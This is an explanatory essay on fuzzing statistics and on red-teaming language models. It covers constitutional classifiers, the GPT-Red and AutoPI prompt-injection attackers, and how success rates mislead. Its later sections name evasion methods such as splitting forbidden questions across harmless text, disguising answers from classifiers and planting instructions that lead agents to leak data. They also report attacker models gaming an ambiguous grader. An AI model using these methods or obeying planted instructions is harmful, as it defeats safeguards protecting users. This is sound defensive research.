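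*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives privilege escalation, where an attacker gains rights on a computer that they shouldn't have, as an example of a fault that fuzzers overlook. A fuzzer could generate an input that does this and count it as a pass, because no check for it exists. The fuzzer's statistical guarantees therefore don't cover such faults.

### The price of one more bug

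Böhme and Falk studied how the number of discoveries grows with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time in total.

Doubling the number of machines halves the time a fuzzer takes to find the known bugs. On one machine, 166 test runs crashed within about six hours, and 512 machines would produce the same number of crashes in under a minute.

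Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of the number of machines running a fuzzer added roughly the same number of new bugs, so the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs. Code coverage mostly grew in the same way or more slowly. In their hypothetical example, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds and fixes five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

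They simulated hundreds of machines by recording runs on single machines and dividing the time stamps by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. The halved search time follows directly from this assumption, but the exponential cost depends on how slowly discoveries arrived in the recorded runs. Real machines would do worse than calculated. In a preliminary trial, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that ran in parallel without sharing their stored files gained little more from the extra machines than fuzzers without feedback did.

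There were also exceptions. In 45 minutes, 64 machines would have covered no more of the network analyser Wireshark than eight would. Coverage of libxml2, a library for reading XML files, suddenly began to rise faster. Böhme and Falk kept fuzzing it for three months and found two separate phases of steady growth. A forecast based on the first would have missed the second.

### Why the cost rises

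Each new bug takes more fuzzing to find because a fuzzer hits some bugs far more often than others. In one set of test programs with known vulnerabilities, LibFuzzer found the vulnerability in the c-ares library within 20 seconds in all 20 runs. It never found those in HarfBuzz and Little CMS in runs of up to six hours.

If a random test triggers a bug with probability p, then n tests trigger it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A run of n tests therefore finds most of the bugs with p well above 1/n and very few of those with p well below it.

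Suppose each test has a one in a million chance of triggering a program's most common bug, a one in two million chance of triggering the next most common, one in four million for the one after that, and so on without end.

| Tests | Expected number of bugs found |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 |
| 2 million | 2.4 |
| 4 million | 3.3 |
| 8 million | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 11.3 |

Suppose bugs are listed from easiest to hardest to find, each half as likely to turn up in a test as the one above it. Doubling the number of tests makes each bug about as easy to find as the one above it was before, so the total found rises by about one. Böhme and Falk ran simulations with 1,000 items whose probabilities varied over many orders of magnitude, and the number found also rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tests. The law would not hold if all the bugs were equally hard to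 find. Reliability growth also slows down because some bugs are harder to find than others.

Security researchers who commented on the study pointed out that how hard a bug is to find depends on the fuzzer. A fuzzer that generates files according to the grammar of their format can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. The exponential law describes the effect of running the same fuzzer on more machines, and a better fuzzer can find the next bug with far fewer.

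### Counting what turned up once

Testers still have to decide when to stop. Böhme describes meeting with a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual security researchers decided, mostly from experience.

Ecologists have a similar problem. In one survey, 102 of them spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest. They identified 6,144 species but could not catch every animal, so they had to estimate what they had missed. In *STADS*, Böhme treats each test input as an animal and the program's behaviour on it as the animal's species. A species can be a branch, a whole path through the code, a crash, or anything else that testers can count.

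Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the basic estimate while working on German naval codes during the Second World War. They wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key that they had not seen before. The Good-Turing estimate of this discovery probability is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of keys seen exactly once and n is the number of messages.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tries this on a simplified simulation of the German system, in which some keys are much more common than others. Among 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated probability of 0.401 that the next message uses a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 412 used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

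A short calculation shows why the species already seen can be used to estimate the chance of finding a new one. A species with probability p appears exactly once in n samples with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that the species is absent from n − 1 samples and appears in the next. Summing over all species shows that the expected value of f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, is exactly the probability that a sample is new after n − 1 others. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many species there are or how common each one is.

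Böhme applied the estimate to a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Estimated probability that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

At the later rate, the fuzzer would find a new path about every 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery, which AFL already displayed, was a much poorer guide. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, although discoveries had become rarer.

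For crashes alone, the failure-free bound is about 30 times lower than the species estimate. If the inputs are treated as independent draws, running 124.8 million of them without a crash puts the crash probability below 2.4 in 100 million at 95% confidence. The species estimate is more useful for measuring how often the fuzzer still reaches unfamiliar behaviour, where crashes may be more common.

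Ecologists also estimate how many species they have missed, using f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. This worked less well for libjpeg-turbo. The formula implied a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours, when the fuzzer had apparently found 98% of them. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, more than the total estimated at 24 hours.

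### From new code to new faults

A new path is usually harmless, so the probability of finding one is only an upper limit on the risk that testers care about. The full chain is

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

Residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a fault not yet found. The discovery probability is the probability that the next input reveals anything new, and the coverage rate is the average number of new things it reveals. Suppose one input in 100 reaches new code. Those inputs reach 30 new blocks on average, and one in 1,000 of those inputs triggers a new fault. If new faults occur only in new code, the coverage rate is 0.3, the discovery probability is 0.01 and the residual risk is 0.00001.

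When each input belongs to exactly one species, as with keys or whole paths, the discovery probability and the coverage rate are the same. When the species are blocks of code, a single input can belong to hundreds of them, and the Good-Turing figure f₁/n estimates only the coverage rate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) use an imaginary program to show how far f₁/n can then be from the discovery probability. Most inputs take a short route through 20 or 30 blocks, but a few take a route of about 1,000. After 99 tests on the short route, four blocks have run exactly once, so f₁/n is 4/99, or about 0.04. The 100th test takes the long route and raises the number of blocks run exactly once to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

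They solve this by counting tests instead of blocks. Their estimate is the number of tests that ran at least one block no other test ran, divided by the total number of tests. The thousand or so new blocks all come from one test, so the count rises only from two to three and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. When the 190th test takes the long route again and branches off partway, the Good-Turing estimate rises from 5.39 to 8.07, while theirs rises from 0.01 to 0.02. They adapted the method from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who were thinking of classical Chinese poems, in which certain characters tend to occur together.

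Lee and Böhme tested their estimator and Good-Turing on eight real programs, with the fuzzer's coverage feedback switched off, and compared the estimates with what the fuzzer found when it kept running. The median error of their estimator was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who wanted to stop fuzzing the database program SQLite once fewer than one input in 1,000 reached new code should have stopped after 6.4 minutes. Using Lee and Böhme's estimator, the tester would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, and using Good-Turing, after almost six hours. For the image library libpng, however, the error of Lee and Böhme's estimator was only 5% smaller than Good-Turing's. For libpcap, which captures network traffic, a tester using either estimator would have continued for more than nine hours when less than two minutes was enough.

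They also tested four programs with real bugs that the fuzzer could find. Their estimates were roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the actual probability of finding a new bug, compared with about 125 to 3,600 times for Good-Turing. Despite this improvement, an estimate of new coverage is still a very loose upper bound on the probability of a fault. Testers who rely on it will stop too late, which wastes computing time but is safer than stopping too early.

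### A fuzzer that changes its own odds

The estimates so far assume that every test is a draw from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design. In the four-byte example, no single change to the original file can trigger the fault, so the next test has zero probability of triggering it. Once the fuzzer has stored a file with three correct bytes, the probability is 1 in 1,024 each time it picks that file. A million tests without a failure before that point are no evidence that later tests won't trigger the fault.

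After ten minutes of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The ecologists' formula gave a forecast of 71.7% for the 15-minute mark, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL adapts its choice of inputs.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially underestimate the risk when applied to fuzzers with feedback. An engineer who stops when such an estimate reaches the allowed risk may have needed to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer. This error is more dangerous than the opposite one, which Lee and Böhme corrected, because it leads the tester to stop too early.

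They proposed two types of correction. The first counts only what has turned up exactly once since the fuzzer last added files to its store, which is when its odds last changed. The second makes a separate estimate for each stored file and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that file. Lee and Böhme later tested both on their eight programs, along with a version of the second that uses their own way of counting.

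| Estimate | Average error, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|
| Only what has happened since the last stored file | about 2,600 times too low |
| A separate estimate for each stored file | about 70 times too high |
| The same, with Lee and Böhme's way of counting | about 33 times too high |

The last of these varied widely, from about twice the true value for SQLite to almost 700 times the true value for jsoncpp, a library that reads JSON data. One reason is that the method gives a high value to newly stored files that the fuzzer has not yet tried to change. Many such files keep the estimate high even when the fuzzer is discovering little. None of the three is accurate enough for a tester to say with any precision how much risk remains.

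A related problem is forecasting how fast a fuzzer will reach new code later in a run. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues take short stretches of a run, during which the odds change little, and shuffle the data within each one. This removes the trend within the stretch, so the standard estimators apply. They then plot the estimates against time on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line to predict later rates. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with the ecologists' formula. But a straight line cannot predict a sudden change like the one in libxml2.

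### Checking the estimators

Estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach are hard to check, since nobody knows the right answer for a large program. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) therefore plan to generate artificial programs in which they know what code can run. They also want to test 12 estimators on 32 real programs. These estimators usually work with blocks of time, such as 15 minutes of fuzzing, rather than single inputs. If the estimate changes much with the length of the blocks, the estimator is probably unreliable.

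*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a second plan, to test a proposed rule for when to trust the estimates. The tester waits until the number of program elements seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. By then, according to the proposal, coverage feedback should have little effect. The researchers will run the same fuzzer with and without feedback, 30 times on each program, for at least seven days each time. If the rule works, the two versions should give matching estimates at that point.

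Both papers describe planned experiments but report no results, so the rule remains a hypothesis. There are reasons to doubt that it will work widely. After a day of fuzzing, libjpeg-turbo had 95 paths seen once and only 42 seen twice. In the earlier example, where each bug is half as likely as the one before, the expected number seen once settles at about twice the number seen twice for as long as the list of bugs continues. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct a program in which the two numbers never become equal, and they want to test the common assumption that such programs are rare. But the halving example follows the same pattern that makes each new bug take exponentially more fuzzing to find, so it may not be rare.

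### Whose next input?

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the next input from this fuzzer, given its current files and the ways it changes them. Böhme notes that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The fuzzer's own profile may have little in common with the operational profile.

Ordinary users might be safer than the estimate suggests, because most of the damaged files that a fuzzer produces will never reach them. They might also be less safe. Suppose an image program crashes on photographs from a new camera that uses an unusual colour format. If none of the starting files has this format, the fuzzer may have almost no chance of producing it, and the estimated risk could be one in a billion, even though the program would crash every time someone opened a photograph from that camera.

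An attacker may not choose inputs at random. They might read the source code, use a different fuzzer, or look at a recent repair and search for the same mistake elsewhere. They need only one input that works, and can then send it as often as they like. The estimate is more relevant to an attacker who runs the same fuzzer from the same starting files, but even then a low estimate can be misleading. If Google's 10 trillion daily inputs were split evenly among 50 projects, a residual risk of one in a billion would mean about 200 hits a day per project.

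### Code that has run is not code that works

Coverage shows which lines of code the tests have never run, and the tests cannot have revealed faults in those lines. But a line that has run many times may still be faulty.

Suppose a program reads a total and a count from a file and computes an average by dividing the total by the count. It crashes only if the count is zero. The first test runs every line, so coverage is 100%. If the fuzzer chooses the count at random from all 32-bit numbers, a million tests have only about one chance in 4,300 of including a zero. From the second test on, no line has run exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero although the fault remains. Lee and Böhme avoid this by treating the number of lines run exactly once as at least one, which gives an estimate of one in a million after a million tests. This is a correct upper limit for the fuzzer, but anyone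 who uses the program on an empty list, whose count is zero, will crash it immediately.

Real fuzzers often try zero and other special values on purpose, so they would probably find this fault. They have more trouble with faults that appear only when several parts of a file have certain values at the same time. Suppose a program makes 40 independent yes-or-no decisions. Two tests can run both sides of every branch, one with all the answers "yes" and the other with all "no". But there are 2^40 possible paths, or about 1.1 trillion, and a fault may appear on only one. Even running every path once would not be enough, because the faulty average lies on a path that the first test had already taken.

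The same problem limits the chain from residual risk to coverage rate. The chain formally includes faults in old code, because the first crash there would count as something new. But until such a crash occurs, the estimate relies on how often the fuzzer reaches new code, which may have little to do with faults that rare values trigger in old code. A falling discovery probability shows that the fuzzer is running out of new code to reach, but it is much weaker evidence that the code already reached is correct.

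### Neurons in place of branches

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned during training. A simple image classifier performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single picture can run all of its code. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

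The comparison with code is weaker than it looks. A line of code that has not run has had no effect on any result, so it makes sense to look for tests that run it, but a neuron with a low output has still taken part in the calculation, and the low value may be what the correct answer required. The threshold is also arbitrary, and raising it can turn high coverage into low coverage for the same network and tests.

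Neuron coverage also ignores combinations. If one neuron in a car's vision system becomes active for bicycles and another for darkness, a picture of a cyclist at noon and a picture of an empty road at night would cover both, yet the network might still fail to recognise a cyclist at night. With 1,000 neurons that are each either active or inactive, as many as 2^1000 combinations (about 10^301) could occur, but neuron coverage is complete once each neuron has been active at some point. Researchers can divide each neuron's range of outputs into smaller intervals and check that tests reach each one, but this still leaves out how neurons act together.

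A network can also fail without any new neuron becoming active. A small change to a picture may slightly alter the outputs of many neurons, which together change the final answer even though no neuron crosses its threshold for the first time. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would then not keep the picture for further changes. Visual noise can also activate neurons that ordinary pictures don't, so a search for higher coverage may drift towards pictures that no camera would take. For these pictures, there may be no correct answer for the oracle to compare with the network's.

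Language models have the same problem. Varied text may activate a large share of a model's neurons while leaving almost every possible conversation untried. A harmful answer can also come from neurons that have all been active many times before. Testers who want to find harmful answers therefore usually search for them directly.

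## Red-teaming language models

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. Red-teamers look mainly for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers questions its developer wants it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. An assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in a stranger's email could send out its user's private files.

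### The parts of a campaign

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran a large campaign to test a defence called constitutional classifiers. These are separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers, and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the campaign in detail.

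A campaign starts with a list of harms, in this case ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Someone without training would need help with many steps to make such a weapon, so an answer to one question is much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. The choice of questions strongly affected the results, since more than 30 of the submitted reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

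Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to act as attackers, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 actively participated. Developers also hire specialist firms, open their systems to the public, or have another language model write the attacks.

The budget limits how hard the attackers try. Over two months, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues used logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

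A person or a model then has to judge the outputs. Sharma and colleagues put each question to a model without safeguards and turned the key facts in its answers into a marking scheme. A language model graded the red-teamers' results, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from the model without safeguards. Some red-teamers exploited this judge by submitting very long answers that collected marks through volume, or by rewording a question until it looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the judge had apparently been easier to exploit than the classifiers.

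Finally, the developer fixes the flaws the attackers found, usually by retraining the model to refuse or by training a filter to recognise the attack. Sometimes the fault lies outside the model and the filter. One apparent universal jailbreak in a report was caused by a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

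Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly automate the search. An attacker model writes an input, the target model responds, and a judge scores the result. The attacker then revises the input, or a training algorithm makes the attacker more likely to write high-scoring inputs. This loop resembles a fuzzer's, but uses the judge's score instead of code coverage to guide the search.

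If an attacker is scored only on success, it has no reason to look for other attacks once one works. Suppose one type of attack succeeds 60% of the time and four others each succeed 30% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker gets the most successes, about 600, by using the 60% attack every time. The developer then has 600 examples of one weakness and none of the other four. Dividing the attempts evenly gives about 360 successes but reveals all five weaknesses.

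Some automated red-teamers therefore reward variety as well:

score = success + λ × novelty,

where λ sets how much novelty counts. Measuring novelty is difficult. If it means different wording, the attacker can change some capital letters or add an irrelevant opening and collect the reward for the same attack. Counting distinct techniques avoids this, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a technique.

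*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a system called ASPIRE, whose results show a trade-off between success rate and the number of distinct vulnerabilities found. A search that only refined earlier attacks had a 45.5% success rate and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a 40.0% success rate and found 81.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacker model it had trained with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train against each other.

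In each round, the training program picks an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender model to carry it out. It also gives GPT-Red, the attacker, a goal, such as making the defender upload private data. GPT-Red can change only one thing the defender will read, for example a search result, because a real outsider would have similarly limited access. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the hidden instruction, and the defender earns one if it ignores the instruction and finishes its task. Both models then learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

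In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Wallace and colleagues got more varied strategies by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each.

A comparison of GPT-Red with people used scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, replacing the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could try drafts on the defender. GPT-Red did substantially better than both the people and GPT-5.5. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones.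 GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios. This is a large improvement over earlier models, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues also excluded some of the strongest attacks and whole types of task from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. It resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, but those attacks were written for older models.

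Wallace and colleagues concede that GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden information, and that people may find scenarios or types of attack it missed. Their evaluations also contain ambiguous cases and grading errors, and attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. For example, one rule banned symbols and pictograms, and an attacker got the defender to reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation.

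### Counting techniques as well as successes

AutoPI, from November 2026, uses a published list of 132 ways to construct a prompt injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. For each scenario, an attacker model writes one injection per entry, then reworks the failures using a judge's diagnosis of each one. To save money, it moves on to the next scenario after the first success.

Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with other attackers on simulated office tasks performed by Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. The others included Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance. AutoPI can also skip the list and keep reworking one strong attack.

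| Attacker | Scenarios broken, at equal computing cost | Techniques with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, sweep of the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, reworking one attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

The technique counts come from runs in which the rivals made more than an equal share of the attempts. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successes included a claim to authority.

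The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI, because the sweep writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. They had a separate model label every attacker's successes from the text alone. With 98 successes from each attacker, the sweep's lead over PIMiner narrowed, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4. The count also depends on the target, because a technique counts only if it works at least once. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, the sweep broke six of 97 scenarios, and only nine techniques worked.

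A search for successful attacks can also miss a target's weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which an attacker free to adapt its methods broke 40% of scenarios in 150 attempts. The attacker broke 64% when Google restricted it to a single technique, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model worse against others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment by He and colleagues, who trained a model on automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates. Attacks from an unseen family then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. This is a modest effect from one experiment, but Anthropic has reported something similar. When it trained Claude to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted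 in text pasted by a user. A model may learn where or in what form attacks usually appear instead of learning to distrust planted instructions in general. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether the greater variety of those attacks would prevent this.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Many researchers instead count the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once, which is usually higher when the attacker gets several tries per goal. Neither figure measures how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the testers choose the attacks.

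Suppose familiar attacks on a model succeed once in 1,000 tries and newly written ones once in 100, and all tries are independent. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of tries, as a fuzzer's chance of hitting a bug does. For newly written attacks, it reaches about 63% after 100 tries.

| Attacks | Tries per goal | Judge | Reported success rate, by goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | Perfect | 0.1% |
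| New | 1 | Perfect | 1% |
| New | 10 | Perfect | 10% |
| New | 100 | Perfect | 63% |
| New | 100 | Misses half of all successes | 39% |
| Familiar | 100 | Perfect | 10% |
| Familiar | 100 | Flags 1% of harmless outputs | 67% |

The same model can appear almost perfectly safe or easy to break. For example, a judge that wrongly reports a successful attack on one try in 100 would, after 100 tries per goal, report a success on 63% of goals even for a model that never failed.

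Testers can remove most false alarms by rechecking each attack reported as successful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in automated attacks on two Claude models, then rechecked the reported successes with a panel of three judge models. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over several attempts, while attacks that disguise the request in a fixed way hardly worked. But rechecking successes does not find harmful outputs that the original judge missed.

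People can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek on a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

The calculation for repeated tries also assumes that every goal is equally hard. If tries always succeed on 1% of goals and never on the others, the average chance per try is still 1%, but 100 tries reach no more goals than one does. Haiku 5.5 was close to this extreme. A standard injection broke 4.1% of scenarios at the first attempt, and independent tries at that rate would have broken 98% after 100 attempts. AutoPI's sweep had broken only 6.2% after as many as 529 varied attempts. Forecasting success after many tries therefore requires information about how the chances vary between goals,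 not just their average.

The choice of attacks can matter even more. Without classifiers, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, while a later version gave harmful answers to 86% of a set of artificial jailbreaks. The later version was not necessarily less safe, because the two sets were selected differently. Sharma and colleagues had kept only the artificial prompts that worked on a model without safety training. They had not filtered the red-teamers' prompts, and only about 16% of those worked on such a model. Safety training therefore stopped only about one in eight of the red-teamers' prompts that could have worked, close to the one in seven it stopped in the artificial set.

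### No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours

None of the 113 reports in Anthropic's first programme contained answers to all ten questions, even with half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote that over 3,000 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. But the system they tested refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

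If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would put that rate below about one per 1,600 hours at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. At that upper limit, 10,000 people spending ten hours each on the system could still find about 64.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because red-teamers learn as they go. The active participants averaged about 26 hours each, so the total hours give little evidence about a jailbreak that takes one person several hundred hours to develop. A hundred people who each start from scratch and work for 26 hours may never find it.

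In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it could have reported another test in which nobody succeeded.

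Anthropic notes that an automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, whereas in real use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which may have attracted more effort.

Later trials tested several new designs. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question through harmless text, or to have the model disguise its answer so that neither side of the exchange looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. They then reduced the computation required by using a small, fast classifier to select exchanges for closer examination. The production version also uses signals from inside the guarded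 model.

In these trials, a high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
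| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the production version had the lowest discovery rate of the four, but this could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of only 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of an improvement. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This calculation treats queries as independent, although one red-teamer may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

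Testers found no universal jailbreaks in the production trial, which lasted about 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, this limits the rate of universal jailbreaks only to at most about one per 580 hours, a weaker limit than the first programme gave. The one universal jailbreak against the second system in the table took 100 hours to find, so a trial needs many people with that much time before it can rule out similar attacks.

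Results for the two-stage system depended on who attacked it. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' failure is therefore weak evidence that the system can resist specialists with better tools, and it cannot rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet.

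Even so, it is useful to know how much effort an attack takes. A jailbreak that takes an expert 100 hours will deter more people than one that anyone can copy from the internet, at least until the expert publishes it. The disguises also made the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this gap suggests attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

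### A narrower jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against hacking and other misuse. The company said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside organisations and its own teams had red-teamed these safeguards for thousands of hours, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Within days, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on the model over a claimed jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The ban lasted about two weeks. Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks may have been accurate, but it did not cover narrower ones, and a suspected narrow one was enough to get the model suspended.

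When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It proposed a scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily someone could obtain it. Red-teaming hours mainly indicate how hard a jailbreak is to discover, and don't directly measure the damage a narrow jailbreak could do. The Decoder reported that Anthropic admitted it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

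### Compared with code and roads

A fuzzer can record exactly which lines of a program have run. Neurons in a language model provide no comparable signal, so red-teamers have to count types of attack or harm instead, and there is no agreed list of these. The list behind AutoPI covers only one kind of attack, grows as people find new techniques, and divides attacks by how someone constructs the text. Another list could divide them by the attacker's goal or by where the text appears, which would give the same tests different coverage.

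Without agreed classes, testers also cannot directly apply the fuzzing estimate of how much remains unseen. The estimate requires counting the classes seen exactly once, but two judges may disagree about whether two prompts use the same technique. Red-teamers also change what they try as they learn, which would bias the estimate just as a fuzzer's feedback does.

Failures can be harder to identify in red-teaming than in driving tests, which also have an incomplete list of scenarios. A collision is usually easy to recognise, but it takes an expert to decide whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon, and the expert may have to know what the person could already find elsewhere.

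People who attack language models study their defences, whereas other drivers don't normally study an automated car's weaknesses in order to cause a crash. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study that retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original tests used attacks that existed before the defences did, and the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. When attackers adapted to the defences, success rates were above 90% for most of them.

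### Finding faults instead of estimating a rate

Many red-teamers would reply that they want to find faults so that developers can fix them, not estimate a rate, and that one working attack proves a fault exists however they found it. By this standard, the campaigns have been useful. They exposed the 128-token software error and the weakness of classifiers that read questions and answers separately, and GPT-Red's attacks helped make GPT-5.6 more resistant than earlier models.

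This is a good defence of red-teaming, but it doesn't justify treating a long search without a successful attack as proof of safety. Developers who cite hours of red-teaming at a product launch are making a claim about the faults that remain. To support it, they have to say who searched, with what tools and time, what counted as a success, and why they expect future attackers to be no more capable than the testers.

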